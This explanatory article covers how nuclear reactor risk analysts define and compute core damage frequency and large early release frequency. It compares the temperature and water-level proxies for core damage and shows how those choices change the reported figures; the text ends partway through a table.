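# Core damage and large early release: how they are defined and whether reported frequencies can be compared

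## What core damage and release frequencies measure

Engineers and regulators often describe a nuclear power plant's accident risk with two figures, core damage frequency and large early release frequency. Core damage frequency is an estimate of how often, on average, a reactor would overheat badly enough to damage its fuel severely. Large early release frequency is an estimate of how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactivity into the environment before people nearby could evacuate. Both come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the ways an accident could unfold and estimate how often each would occur. Most people outside the United States call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants in 1975.

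### From lost cooling to a release

The core of a reactor holds uranium fuel, usually as small ceramic pellets stacked inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding. Splitting uranium atoms heats the pellets, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam forms in the vessel that holds the core. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water stays liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to a second loop, where the steam forms.

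Splitting the atoms produces fragments called fission products, many of them intensely radioactive. Three barriers keep them from escaping: the cladding, the reactor vessel with its piping, and the containment, a gas-tight building of steel or reinforced concrete around the reactor.

Control rods can stop fission within seconds, but the fission products continue to decay and give off heat. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and can still be 1 percent a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 180 megawatts at first and 30 megawatts the next day. A reactor therefore needs working pumps, electricity to run them and somewhere to send the heat long after shutdown.

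If cooling stops, the water left in the vessel boils away. Once the water level drops below the top of the fuel, only steam cools the exposed part, and the cladding there gets hotter. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. The cladding bursts and releases the radioactive gases inside. If no water returns, the fuel melts, slumps to the bottom of the vessel and may break through it.

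At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered, and began to move on a large scale about 80 minutes after that (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). In simulations of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, fuel first moved one to two hours after the first damage.

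How much radioactivity then reaches the public depends on the containment. It can fail because the pressure inside rises too far, because molten fuel erodes through it, or because a valve that should seal a pipe stays open. Radioactivity can also escape by containment bypass, a path that never passes through the building's atmosphere. For example, a low-pressure pipe connected to the high-pressure reactor system can burst outside the building. Operators may also vent the containment on purpose to keep it from rupturing.

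Three Mile Island and Fukushima both suffered core damage, but they released very different amounts of radioactive material. Siu and colleagues list about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine-131 from Three Mile Island and about 130,000 from the three damaged Fukushima reactors together. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) The Fukushima releases came about 11 hours after the damage at Unit 1 and 32 hours after it at Unit 2. A tally of core damage accidents alone would count each of these reactors once, regardless of how much it released or when.

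### The three levels of PRA

PRA divides this chain of events into three levels. A Level 1 PRA runs from the first fault to the onset of core damage. A Level 2 PRA starts from the damaged core, follows what happens in the vessel and the containment, and sorts the outcomes into release categories, groups of accident sequences whose releases are similar in size and timing. A Level 3 PRA adds weather, population and emergency response in order to estimate deaths, illness and sometimes economic loss.

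Three frequencies summarize the first two levels:

- Core damage frequency (CDF) is the summed frequency of all sequences that analysts count as core damage.
- Large release frequency (LRF) is the summed frequency of all releases above some size, whenever they occur.
- Large early release frequency (LERF) is the summed frequency of releases that are both large and early, where "early" usually means before people nearby can be protected.

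*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that most operating reactors in the countries surveyed by an international working group on risk assessment have Level 1 and Level 2 studies. Level 3 studies are less common, though the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea do them. The published figures for most plants therefore don't estimate harm to people. American regulators use CDF as a stand-in for the risk of dying later from cancer, and LERF as a stand-in for the risk of dying within months from acute radiation. Both are much easier to compute than the deaths themselves, but their values depend on how analysts define the event, and Gordon and colleagues find that countries define "large" and "early" differently.

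### How analysts compute a frequency

A sequence begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. Analysts estimate how many times a year it occurs, then estimate the probability that each safeguard that should respond will fail. For each safeguard they need a success criterion, the minimum equipment and operator action that will prevent core damage in that sequence, such as one of two pumps running within half an hour.

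Analysts draw these branching possibilities as an event tree. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) illustrates one with a parachute jump. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the reserve may open, with the same result. If both fail, the jumper is a casualty. The frequency of casualties is the number of jumps a year multiplied by the probability that the main parachute fails and by the probability that the reserve also fails once the main one has failed.

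A reactor works the same way with more branches:

frequency of a sequence = initiating events per year × probability of each failure that follows

CDF = the sum of these products over every sequence that ends in core damage

Consider an invented reactor with only three such sequences.

In sequence A, the plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. The probability that both emergency generators fail is 0.001, and the probability that power returns too late to save the core is 0.2. Sequence A therefore damages the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001 times a year, or 1 × 10⁻⁵. In sequence B, a small pipe breaks 0.002 times a year, and the probability that the pumps meant to replace the lost water fail is 0.002. In sequence C, the normal water supply to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor, fails 0.1 times a year. The probability that the backup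 supply fails is 0.0001, and the probability that operators fail to cool the core another way is 0.1.

A Level 2 analysis then assigns containment probabilities to each sequence. Suppose core damage leads to a large release 30 percent of the time in sequence A and 10 percent of the time in B and C. Suppose also that the release is both large and early in 5 percent of cases in A and B, and in 10 percent in C.

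| Sequence | CDF, per year | LRF, per year | LERF, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grid power lost | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B: small pipe break | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C: water supply lost | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sum | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The failure probabilities depend on what has already gone wrong. If each emergency generator failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. The example uses once in 1,000 because a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, can disable both. Adding the sequences together also assumes, as Siu and colleagues set out, that the plant does not change over the period, that one initiating event does not make another more likely, and that no two happen at exactly the same moment.

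A real PRA contains thousands or even millions of sequences, and the logic at each branch is yes or no, so a pump either works or fails and the core ends up either damaged or safe. Siu and colleagues point out that each sequence represents a group of possible accidents that differ in their exact timing. Because real overheating happens by degrees, analysts have to choose a threshold for core damage, usually a temperature or a water level that a computer code can calculate.

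Suppose that in sequence A of the invented reactor there is a further probability of 0.1 that power returns late. The water has already dropped below the top of the fuel and some tubes have overheated, but the pumps refill the vessel and the damage stops there. An analyst with a lenient definition of core damage would count this outcome as safe, while one with a strict definition would add 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, to the total. The strict definition therefore raises CDF from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of a third, with no change to the plant. If the containment holds in all of these extra cases, LRF and LERF do not change.

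### What "per reactor-year" means

A reactor-year is one calendar year in the operating life of one reactor, whatever its power level, so five reactors operating for one year accumulate five reactor-years. Some analysts instead give figures per reactor-critical-year, a year of continuous running. For a reactor that runs 90 percent of the time, 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per critical year equals 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ per calendar year from accidents at power. Accidents during shutdown need a separate calculation.

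A CDF of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year means that a reactor has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage in each year of operation. In this kind of model the chance is the same in the last year as in the first, so the figure does not predict 100,000 years of safe operation followed by an accident. Over 60 years of operation the chance of core damage is about 60 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,700. Across 100 such reactors, the chance of core damage in at least one is about 1 in 1,000 each year. For the actual US fleet, Siu and colleagues estimated about 5 in 1,000 per year, or 5 percent over a decade, if the plants stayed as they were.

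Accident frequency can also be estimated by dividing past accidents by past reactor-years, but the result depends heavily on what each author counts, as the attempts that Siu and colleagues collected after Fukushima show. In 2011, Cochran counted 11 accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, including several at early and experimental reactors, and got 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. In 2012, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence counted only the four reactors whose accidents had the highest international severity rating. Over almost the same number of reactor-years, they got 2 × 10⁻⁴ after a small downward adjustment. Another author treated the three Fukushima reactors as a single event. Such averages also assume that every reactor in the group is alike. Siu and colleagues reject this assumption because designs, sites and rules differ and plants have improved since the early accidents. Large gaps between the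 historical rate and PRA results are still a good reason to check the models.

PRA figures are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more between the low and high ends of the range. Suppose analysts are 90 percent confident that a plant's CDF lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, with the uncertainty distributed symmetrically around 10⁻⁵ on a logarithmic scale. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ because a few high values raise it. A report could give either number as the CDF, although American guidance asks for the mean. The stated range usually excludes uncertainty about the model itself, and it cannot cover events the analysts left out, such as sabotage.

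Even within one country, published figures vary widely. For 61 American reactors, Siu and colleagues found CDF estimates from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a 25-fold range. For 55 reactors with LERF estimates, the range was nearly 400-fold. They attribute the spread to differences in both the plants and how analysts modeled them. Estimates for the US fleet as a whole also fell by about half between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, partly because owners improved their plants and partly because analysts improved their models. A difference between two reported values may therefore reflect differences in safety, in how analysts defined and counted accidents, or both.

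## How core damage is defined

Analysts in the United States take their definition of core damage from a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish together. ASME issued the first version in 2002, and in 2008 the two societies combined it with ANS standards on fires and external hazards. The current edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), covers light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, while they run at power.

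The NRC glossary reproduces the definition from an earlier edition of the ASME/ANS standard. Under that definition, a core counts as damaged once it has lost its covering of water and become so hot that analysts anticipate severe damage to the fuel and prolonged oxidation, a reaction between the hot cladding and steam. The damage must involve enough of the core that the radioactive material, if it escaped, would affect the health of people off the site. ASME and ANS revised the standard substantially in 2022 but kept its overall intent, and made mostly editorial changes in 2024.

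The NRC's shorter definition is damage that could lead to a release from the core that could affect public health. In practice, a Level 1 PRA counts the onset of such damage, the point at which a harmful release becomes possible unless someone stops the accident at once. Melting comes later, and the NRC notes that people sometimes wrongly use "core melt" as a synonym for core damage. If a core passes the onset of damage but gets its water back and never melts, the PRA still counts it. A Level 2 PRA starts at the same point, so its release calculation also excludes accidents that fall short of the chosen threshold for core damage.

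### What a computer code can test

Analysts simulate a sequence with a computer code to decide whether it ends in core damage. The NRC uses MELCOR, and American plant owners mostly use MAAP. Both codes track water, steam and temperatures through the reactor over time, so they can show whether the core is uncovered and how hot it gets.

The rest of the definition is harder to test. Whether analysts should "anticipate" prolonged oxidation depends on what happens next. If a pump starts two minutes later, the oxidation may stop. The definition gives no duration for "prolonged" and no measure of "severe".

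The condition that damage involve enough of the core is even further from anything a Level 1 calculation produces. To check it directly, an analyst would need to know how many tubes fail, how much radioactivity each one releases, how much of that leaves the building, and who lives downwind, which are Level 2 and Level 3 questions. The most common test, peak cladding temperature, does not address the condition at all, because it is the temperature of the hottest spot in a core that may contain 50,000 tubes.

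In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow to part of Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, and fuel in two assemblies melted. Very little radioactivity got out. This would be core damage under a peak-temperature test, but an analyst applying the American wording could reasonably decide that too little of the core was involved.

Analysts therefore replace the definition with a proxy, a quantity they can calculate with a code and treat as a sign of core damage. How fuel overheats helps explain the choice.

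### From falling water to runaway oxidation

Steam bubbles make boiling water stand higher in the core than the same water would without them. Engineers call the height of the bubbly mixture the swollen level and the height without the bubbles the collapsed level. The fuel tubes stay wet up to about the swollen level. The collapsed level is lower, so it drops below the top of the fuel sooner as the core loses water.

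Steam rising from the lower part of the core can cool the bare tubes for a while. As the water level drops, however, less fuel remains under water to make steam and more fuel needs cooling, so the cladding heats up from its normal temperature of about 650 °F (340 °C).

Cladding weakens as it heats, and the gas inside the tube pushes outward on it. At roughly 1,300 to 1,700 °F (700 to 930 °C), the tube balloons and bursts, releasing the radioactive gases that had collected between the pellets and the cladding. Most of the radioactive material is still inside the pellets, which do not melt until about 5,200 °F (2,850 °C).

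Meanwhile the steam attacks the metal. Cladding is mostly zirconium, and zirconium takes oxygen from steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂ + heat

The reaction gives off about 6 megajoules for each kilogram of zirconium. If a tenth of a fuel rod's cladding reacted and none of the heat escaped, the whole rod, pellets included, would get nearly 600 °F (about 320 °C) hotter.

The speed of the reaction depends steeply on temperature. At a constant temperature, the amount of zirconium consumed per unit of surface, *w*, follows

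*w*² = *K* × *t*, with *K* = *A* × e^(−*B*/*T*)

where *t* is time, *T* is absolute temperature, and *A* and *B* are constants that experimenters measure. In an equation that Baker and Just published in 1962, which American safety rules still use, *B* is about 22,900 kelvin. Between 1,800 °F and 2,200 °F (1,255 and 1,478 kelvin), *K* therefore grows about 15-fold. For a given thickness of oxide, the reaction runs 15 times as fast and produces heat 15 times as fast.

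Cooling improves far less over the same range. If the surrounding steam is at 1,000 °F, the temperature difference that drives heat out of the cladding rises by half, from 800 to 1,200 °F. At some temperature the reaction therefore makes heat faster than the steam removes it. The excess heat makes the cladding hotter, which speeds up the reaction further. Engineers call this runaway or autocatalytic oxidation.

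The reaction slows as the oxide layer thickens, because steam has to get through that layer, and a shortage of steam can also slow it. Returning water can stop the reaction by cooling the metal, although the first water to arrive also supplies fresh steam. At about 2,876 °F (1,580 °C), oxidation speeds up again because the oxide's crystal structure changes.

The NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment End-State* (2014) shows this acceleration in a simulation of Byron Unit 1, a pressurized-water reactor in Illinois. In the base case of one accident, the hottest cladding took about 15 minutes to heat from 1,200 °F to 2,200 °F, then about two minutes to rise another 800 °F.

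### Thirteen proxies

Analysts can measure something at each stage of this process, and they have used most of these measurements as proxies for core damage. The NRC compendium compares 13 such proxies, which it calls surrogates.

| Proxy: core damage begins when... | Origin |
|---|---|
| Water drops below the top of the fuel | Traditional in some PRAs of pressurized-water reactors |
| Water drops below two thirds of the fuel's height | None given |
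| Water drops below one third of the fuel's height | Traditional in some PRAs of boiling-water reactors |
| Peak cladding temperature passes 1,200 °F (649 °C) | Common with codes known to under-predict heating |
| Coolant leaving the core passes 1,200 °F (649 °C) | Trigger for switching to severe-accident procedures at some plants |
| Fuel first releases noble gases, such as xenon | Same as a cladding temperature of 1,652 °F (900 °C) in these simulations |
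| Hydrogen passes 1% of what all the core's zirconium could produce | Emergency-cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46 |
| Fuel has released more than 3% of its cesium | Share that the NRC assumes escapes when tubes burst but cooling continues |
| Peak cladding temperature passes 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | Emergency-cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46 |
| Oxide passes 17% of the cladding's thickness | Emergency-cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46 |
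| Peak cladding temperature passes 2,500 °F (1,371 °C) | None given |
| Peak cladding temperature passes 2,876 °F (1,580 °C) | Speed-up of oxidation as the oxide changes structure |
| Peak cladding temperature passes 3,000 °F (1,649 °C) | None given |

The markers are listed roughly in the order a core would reach them, though the order can change with the accident. The water-level proxies indicate a threat to the fuel, which may still be intact when the water falls below its top. The gas and cesium proxies indicate that radioactivity is leaving the fuel. The hotter temperature proxies indicate that runaway oxidation is near or under way. None of them requires the fuel to melt.

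Analysts can also calculate the same proxy differently, so "water below the top of the fuel" is a slightly different event for Byron, Surry and Peach Bottom. The compendium uses the collapsed water level for Byron and the swollen level for Surry, a pressurized-water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania. The Surry simulation divides the core into five rings and takes the lowest level among them, while the Peach Bottom simulation uses only the third ring.

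The oxide and cesium proxies also depend on modeling choices. In place of the oxide layer's thickness, the analysts used the mass of zirconium oxide divided by the mass of zirconium. For Byron and Peach Bottom, these masses included metal from other parts of the core, such as guide tubes. When the analysts repeated one Byron case with the cladding alone, the time of core damage changed by less than a minute. The cesium result was more sensitive. In the Byron model, more than 3 percent of the cesium is in the gap between pellets and cladding, so the cesium proxy is met when the cladding first bursts, but in the Surry and Peach Bottom models the gap holds less than 3 percent, so the proxy is met only later, once cesium starts coming out of the pellets.

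### Where 2,200 °F comes from

The NRC compendium recommends 2,200 °F for MELCOR calculations of accidents at full power. The number comes from a rule on the design of emergency cooling systems.

Section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46) came out of a long public hearing on emergency cooling held by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, which issued its decision on December 28, 1973. The rule requires the owner of a light-water reactor to show by calculation that if a coolant pipe breaks, the emergency pumps will keep the cladding below 2,200 °F, oxidation will not go through more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, and the hydrogen produced will stay below 1 percent of the maximum possible. All three limits are among the 13 proxies.

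According to the NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*, the Commission chose 2,200 °F to prevent runaway or otherwise excessive reaction between the cladding and steam. Another concern was that oxidation makes cladding brittle, and brittle tubes can shatter when cold water returns. Laboratory tests before the decision had shown that cladding lost ductility faster when it oxidized above about this temperature.

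The rule sets 2,200 °F as a limit that a properly cooled core must stay below, and a core that just exceeds it has not necessarily suffered severe damage. In PRA, however, crossing the limit now counts as the beginning of core damage.

There are good reasons to reuse the 2,200 °F limit as a proxy for core damage. Regulators have already judged that the core remains coolable below it, so an analyst can defend counting a sequence that stays below it as a success. Just above it, the core is close to runaway oxidation, and the Byron example shows how little time may remain. The core would usually reach a marker a few hundred degrees higher only minutes later. Every suitable code already calculates the relevant temperature. Esmaili, Helton and colleagues (2011) set out a basis for the proxy in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* before using MELCOR to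 check the NRC's own risk models of Surry and Peach Bottom.

Their study also shows how a proxy becomes a success criterion. When the normal heat-removal system fails, operators of a pressurized-water reactor can pump cold water in and let hot fluid out through relief valves. Analysts simulate this with one valve open, then with two, and check whether the core stays below the proxy's limit in each case. After the MELCOR runs, the NRC changed its models of six Westinghouse plants to require one open valve instead of two. In a PRA with that change, fewer valve failures lead to core damage. Esmaili and colleagues did the study partly because PRAs of similar plants used inconsistent success criteria.

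Calculations for the cooling rule usually cover a large pipe break, which empties the reactor quickly, and often add deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The NRC compendium models slower accidents with realistic assumptions and a different kind of code, MELCOR. It cautions that the borrowed limits are therefore reached in a different order than in the licensing calculations. A plant's PRA result at 2,200 °F is not evidence about whether the plant complies with the rule.

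### The challenge to the limit

A proxy at 2,200 °F is conservative only if runaway oxidation starts at a higher temperature. In November 2009 Mark Edward Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the cooling rule, arguing that runaway oxidation can start below 2,200 °F. In June 2010 he and Raymond Shadis filed a related request for the New England Coalition, which wanted a lower limit at the Vermont Yankee plant. The NRC considered the two requests together as PRM-50-93/95.

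Leyse relied on experiments with bundles of fuel rods, in which rods heat each other and interfere with the flow of steam. In his main example, an American test from around 1970 called Zr2K, some points on the bundle heated by several hundred degrees Fahrenheit within about 20 seconds. This began after the cladding had reached 2,100 to 2,200 °F. He also cited severe-damage experiments from the following decades, including a German series called CORA. Leyse argued that the standard oxidation equations predicted runaway at too high a temperature. In computer runs, it occurred at about 2,600 °F with the Baker-Just equation and about 2,700 °F with the newer Cathcart-Pawel equation, but he believed the experiments showed it at far lower temperatures.

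The NRC staff disagreed, replying that the hearings in the 1970s had already covered the Zr2K data and that the later experiments did not support Leyse's reading. In the 11 CORA tests they reviewed, the bundles heated at about 1 °C per second at first and faster above 2,012 °F, generally reaching 3 or 4 °C per second as they neared 2,200 °F. The fastest rate below 2,200 °F was 8 °C per second, and rates near 15 °C per second occurred only above that temperature. In a 1984 test at a Canadian reactor, operators could easily control oxidation at 2,200 °F by adding coolant. In a 1985 test there with 12 ruptured rods, runaway began between 2,500 and 2,600 °F. The staff found no technical basis for calling the 2,200 °F limit nonconservative.

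The staff have the better evidence on the temperature at which runaway begins, but the dispute is partly about what counts as runaway. A rise of 300 °F in 20 seconds is about 8 °C per second, the same as the fastest rate that the staff found below the 2,200 °F limit in the CORA experiments and did not regard as runaway. Heating in those experiments was already speeding up below the limit and did not change suddenly there. For a PRA, 2,200 °F is therefore a reasonable threshold, but choosing 2,100 °F or 2,400 °F would not be a physical error.

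Errors in the equations also carry over to PRA, because a code that relies on them can put a core on the wrong side of a fixed temperature. When the NRC applied the Cathcart-Pawel equation to 15 experiments with changing temperatures, the equation matched or overestimated the measured oxide in 13 and underestimated it in two. Staff considered this acceptable for an equation meant to give realistic results.

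### Which proxies the standard accepts

The ASME/ANS standard does not impose a single proxy. One of its detailed requirements on success criteria, SC-A2, obliges analysts to specify the quantities and limits they use to determine core damage. For the more demanding grades of PRA, the choice must be as realistic as practical, and the limits must leave enough margin for the weaknesses of the code. In the 2009 edition the requirement comes with examples that earlier PRAs had used:

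| Reactor | Type of code | Example of an acceptable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water | Not specified | Collapsed level below one third of the core's height |
| Boiling-water | Not specified | Peak core temperature above 2,500 °F |
| Pressurized-water | Not specified | Collapsed level below the top of the fuel for a prolonged period |
| Pressurized-water | Detailed model of the core | Peak core temperature above 2,200 °F |
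| Pressurized-water | Simplified model of the core | Peak core temperature above 1,800 °F (982 °C) |
| Pressurized-water | Simplified model of the core | Coolant leaving the core above 1,200 °F for 30 minutes |

The temperature limits differ between codes because a simplified code may treat the core as one lump or a few. The temperature of a lump is an average over many tubes, and the hottest tube can be far hotter. A limit of 1,800 °F on the average is meant to identify about the same accidents as a limit of 2,200 °F on a closer estimate of the peak. The 1,200 °F cladding proxy in the NRC compendium has the same purpose for codes known to under-predict heating. A PRA report that gives the temperature limit without the code therefore gives an incomplete definition of core damage.

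Tradition partly explains the difference between the two reactor types. Boiling-water reactor analysts have long counted on steam to cool the upper part of the fuel, so their water-level limit is lower in the core. The 2,500 °F example explains one entry whose origin the NRC compendium does not list.

Small differences in wording also affect the reported CDF. In the standard's example for pressurized-water reactors, the water must stay below the top of the fuel "for a prolonged period". The compendium's definition is met as soon as the water drops below the top, even if pumps refill the vessel a minute later. An analyst who used this stricter definition would report a higher CDF for the same plant.

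### Core damage in Canadian reactors

The proxies so far all assume a single vessel full of upright fuel rods. CANDU reactors, the Canadian design, have no such vessel. Their fuel sits in 380 to 480 horizontal pressure tubes, depending on the plant, and coolant flows through the tubes at high pressure. The tubes run through a large tank of cool heavy water at low pressure. This water is the moderator, which slows neutrons so that fission can continue, and it has its own cooling system.

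The moderator tank gives CANDU reactors an additional defense. If a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling water fails to arrive, the fuel heats up and its cladding may burst and react with steam. The hot pressure tube sags or swells until it touches the outer tube that separates it from the moderator, and heat flows into the cool water in the tank. The fuel is damaged and has released radioactive gases, but the fuel channels stay in place. Canadian analysts call this limited core damage.

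If moderator cooling also fails, the water in the tank slowly boils away. The uncovered channels sag, break and collapse to the bottom of the tank, and the core loses its shape. Analysts call this severe core damage, and Canadian operators usually report the severe core damage frequency alongside LRF.

Damage is therefore severe, rather than limited, once the core loses its structure. A peak cladding temperature of 2,200 °F does not mark this point, because fuel in a CANDU channel can exceed that temperature while the core keeps its shape. At a hypothetical plant, pipe breaks with failed emergency cooling occur 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and the moderator also fails in 1 of 20 such cases. These accidents would cause severe core damage 1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. An analyst who counted every accident with widespread overheating would report 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 20 times as high.

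The Canadian distinction between limited and severe core damage reflects a difference in risk to the public, because keeping the channels in place prevents molten material from gathering in the tank and makes a large release much less likely. Some accidents that Canadian analysts class as limited damage would still fit the American definition of core damage, because the radioactive material released from hundreds of channels could harm people if it escaped. A Canadian severe core damage frequency and an American CDF therefore measure different events, though both often appear under the heading of core damage.

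### Reactors with other fuels

The concept of core damage also applies to sodium-cooled reactors, but it needs a different marker. Their fuel sits in steel tubes, which can overheat and fail, and the coolant is liquid sodium. The 2,200 °F temperature has no special meaning in these reactors because there is no zirconium or steam to react.

The idea of core damage does not fit coated-particle fuel well. Each particle is about a millimeter across and has a kernel of uranium fuel inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which act as a miniature containment. Tests show that the coatings hold most fission products for hundreds of hours at 2,900 °F (1,600 °C), far above the temperature at which zirconium cladding would burn. Designers of gas-cooled reactors that use this fuel try to keep the whole core below 2,900 °F even with no pumps running.

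In such a core, damage has no obvious starting point. A few particles in every hundred thousand may be defective from the factory, and more fail gradually as the temperature rises. Analysts could define core damage as the failure of 0.1 percent of the particles, or 1 percent, but there is no equivalent of runaway oxidation to guide the choice. They can instead calculate the amount of radioactivity released, which is a more direct measure of danger.

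In most molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that circulates through the plant. Because the fuel is already liquid, melting does not indicate an accident. Radioactive gases bubble out of the salt during normal operation, and the plant must collect and store them. Important accidents include salt leaks from pipes and failures of the gas storage system, which can release radioactivity without damage to the core. Such a reactor might have a CDF close to zero, but that would be a poor measure of its safety.

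American regulators faced this problem when Congress directed the NRC in 2019 to write licensing rules for any type of reactor. White (2024) traces the resulting debate in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The industry had already developed a method, the Licensing Modernization Project, in which applicants for advanced reactors compare the plant's risk with health objectives that the NRC set in 1986. These objectives limit the added risk of death for people living near a plant of any design. CDF and LERF are substitutes for them at light-water reactors. X-energy, whose reactor uses coated fuel particles, was among the companies interested in the method.

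The NRC staff's March 2023 draft of the new rules would have required every applicant to demonstrate compliance with the health objectives. In White's view, this effectively made a detailed PRA necessary and ruled out other methods. The commissioners rejected the requirement. Commissioner Wright voted to let each applicant define its own measure or set of measures for the whole plant. Applicants could use the health objectives, CDF, LRF, LERF or something new that they justified.

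The NRC (2026) announced the final rule, 10 CFR Part 53, on March 25, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. It applies to light-water reactors and to designs that use other coolants. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), applicants must consider risk explicitly through PRA, another systematic method or both. That flexibility appears to let the developer of a molten-salt reactor describe its risk without inventing a core damage event. It also means that two plants licensed under the rule could publish frequencies for different events.

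## How much the choice of proxy changes the result

The choice of proxy can change a core damage frequency by determining whether an accident counts as core damage when cooling returns late, and by changing how much time operators have to restore cooling. The NRC compendium offers the most direct evidence on both effects. Its analysts simulated accidents with MELCOR and recorded when the core reached each of the 13 proxies in the same run, so only the definition of core damage differed.

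### Four simulated accidents

The analysts chose four accidents at three plants and varied the assumptions in each, for a total of 55 cases. They assumed several equipment failures at once, so the cases are not a sample of likely accidents.

The first accident happens at Byron while the reactor runs at full power. An electrical fault closes the valves that let water into the steam generators, and the backup feedwater fails too. After 20 minutes, operators open a relief valve and start a pump to push cold water through the core. The steam generators then boil dry, the reactor pressure rises too high for the pump, and no water gets in for more than an hour. The other Byron accident begins a day after shutdown, when a pipe breaks outside the containment and leaks about 1,000 gallons a minute while operators take no action.

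In the Surry scenario, one steam generator tube breaks. Pumps replace the lost water with water from a storage tank, but operators neither cool the reactor down nor refill the tank, which eventually runs dry. In the Peach Bottom scenario, the plant loses all alternating-current power. A steam-driven pump keeps the core covered until its control batteries run out at 8 hours.

| Accident | Water below top of fuel | Cladding passes 1,200 °F | Cladding passes 2,200 °F | Last proxy reached | First to last |
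|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron, at power | 1.35 h | 1.66 h | 1.91 h | 1.94 h | 0.59 h |
| Byron, shut down | 0.75 h | 2.87 h | 3.34 h | 3.55 h | 2.80 h |
| Surry | 34.67 h | 37.17 h | 37.90 h | 38.15 h | 3.48 h |
| Peach Bottom | 9.60 h | 10.36 h | 10.99 h | 11.14 h | 1.54 h |

In all four accidents, the water dropped below the top of the fuel before the core reached any other proxy. The last proxy was the 3,000 °F limit at Surry, the oxide limit at Byron when shut down, and the cesium limit at Peach Bottom. At Byron at power, the core reached the oxide and 3,000 °F limits last, at the same time. In every case, the core reached 2,200 °F between 2 and 15 minutes before the last proxy.

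Most of the gap is therefore the time between the water dropping below the top of the fuel and the fuel overheating. A simple heat balance in the compendium explains why this takes a while. Only the submerged part of the fuel heats the water, so boiling slows as the level drops. If *f* is the fraction of the core still under water, then

*f* = e^(−*E*/(*M* × *h*))

where *E* is the decay heat that the whole core has produced since the water reached the top of the fuel, *M* is the mass of water that fills the core region, and *h* is the heat needed to boil a kilogram of it. Lowering the water from the top of the fuel to one third of its height takes 1.1 × *M* × *h* of decay heat. Lowering it from there to one tenth, where it stood when the cladding reached 2,200 °F in a simulated power loss at Byron, takes another 1.2 × *M* × *h*.

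The analysts used this balance to estimate when Byron's core would overheat after losing all alternating-current power. They calculated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in 116 minutes and the cladding would reach 2,200 °F in 149 minutes. MELCOR gave 117 and 154 minutes. The hand calculation gives slightly earlier times because some of the heat actually warms the fuel instead of boiling water.

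Decay heat declines with time, so the gap between the first and last proxies is wider in accidents that start later. In the Peach Bottom variants, the gap was 1.1 hours when the pump stopped at 2 hours, 1.3 hours when it stopped at 5 hours, and about 1.9 hours when it stopped at nearly 14 hours. The gap was widest in a variant of the Byron shutdown accident with a much smaller leak, where the water dropped below the top of the fuel at 16.8 hours and the core reached the last proxy at 24.0 hours. The cladding took four and a half hours to heat from 1,200 to 2,200 °F, then seven minutes to reach 3,000 °F.

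Other assumptions often affected timing more than the choice of proxy did. In the Surry variants that reached core damage, the cladding passed 2,200 °F after 5 to 43 hours, depending mainly on how many tubes broke and what operators did with the valves and pumps. Within any one variant, changing the proxy moved the time by no more than about 4 hours.

### Accidents that count under one proxy but not another

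If nothing restores cooling, the core eventually reaches every proxy, so the choice of proxy affects only the time at which core damage is counted. If cooling returns after the fuel has begun to dry out, or was nearly sufficient all along, the choice also affects whether the accident counts as core damage. At Surry and Peach Bottom, every variant that uncovered the fuel went on to reach all 13 proxies, but at Byron six such variants did not.

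| Proxy | Byron at power: cases counted, of 9 | Byron shut down: cases counted, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Water below top of fuel | 9 | 14 |
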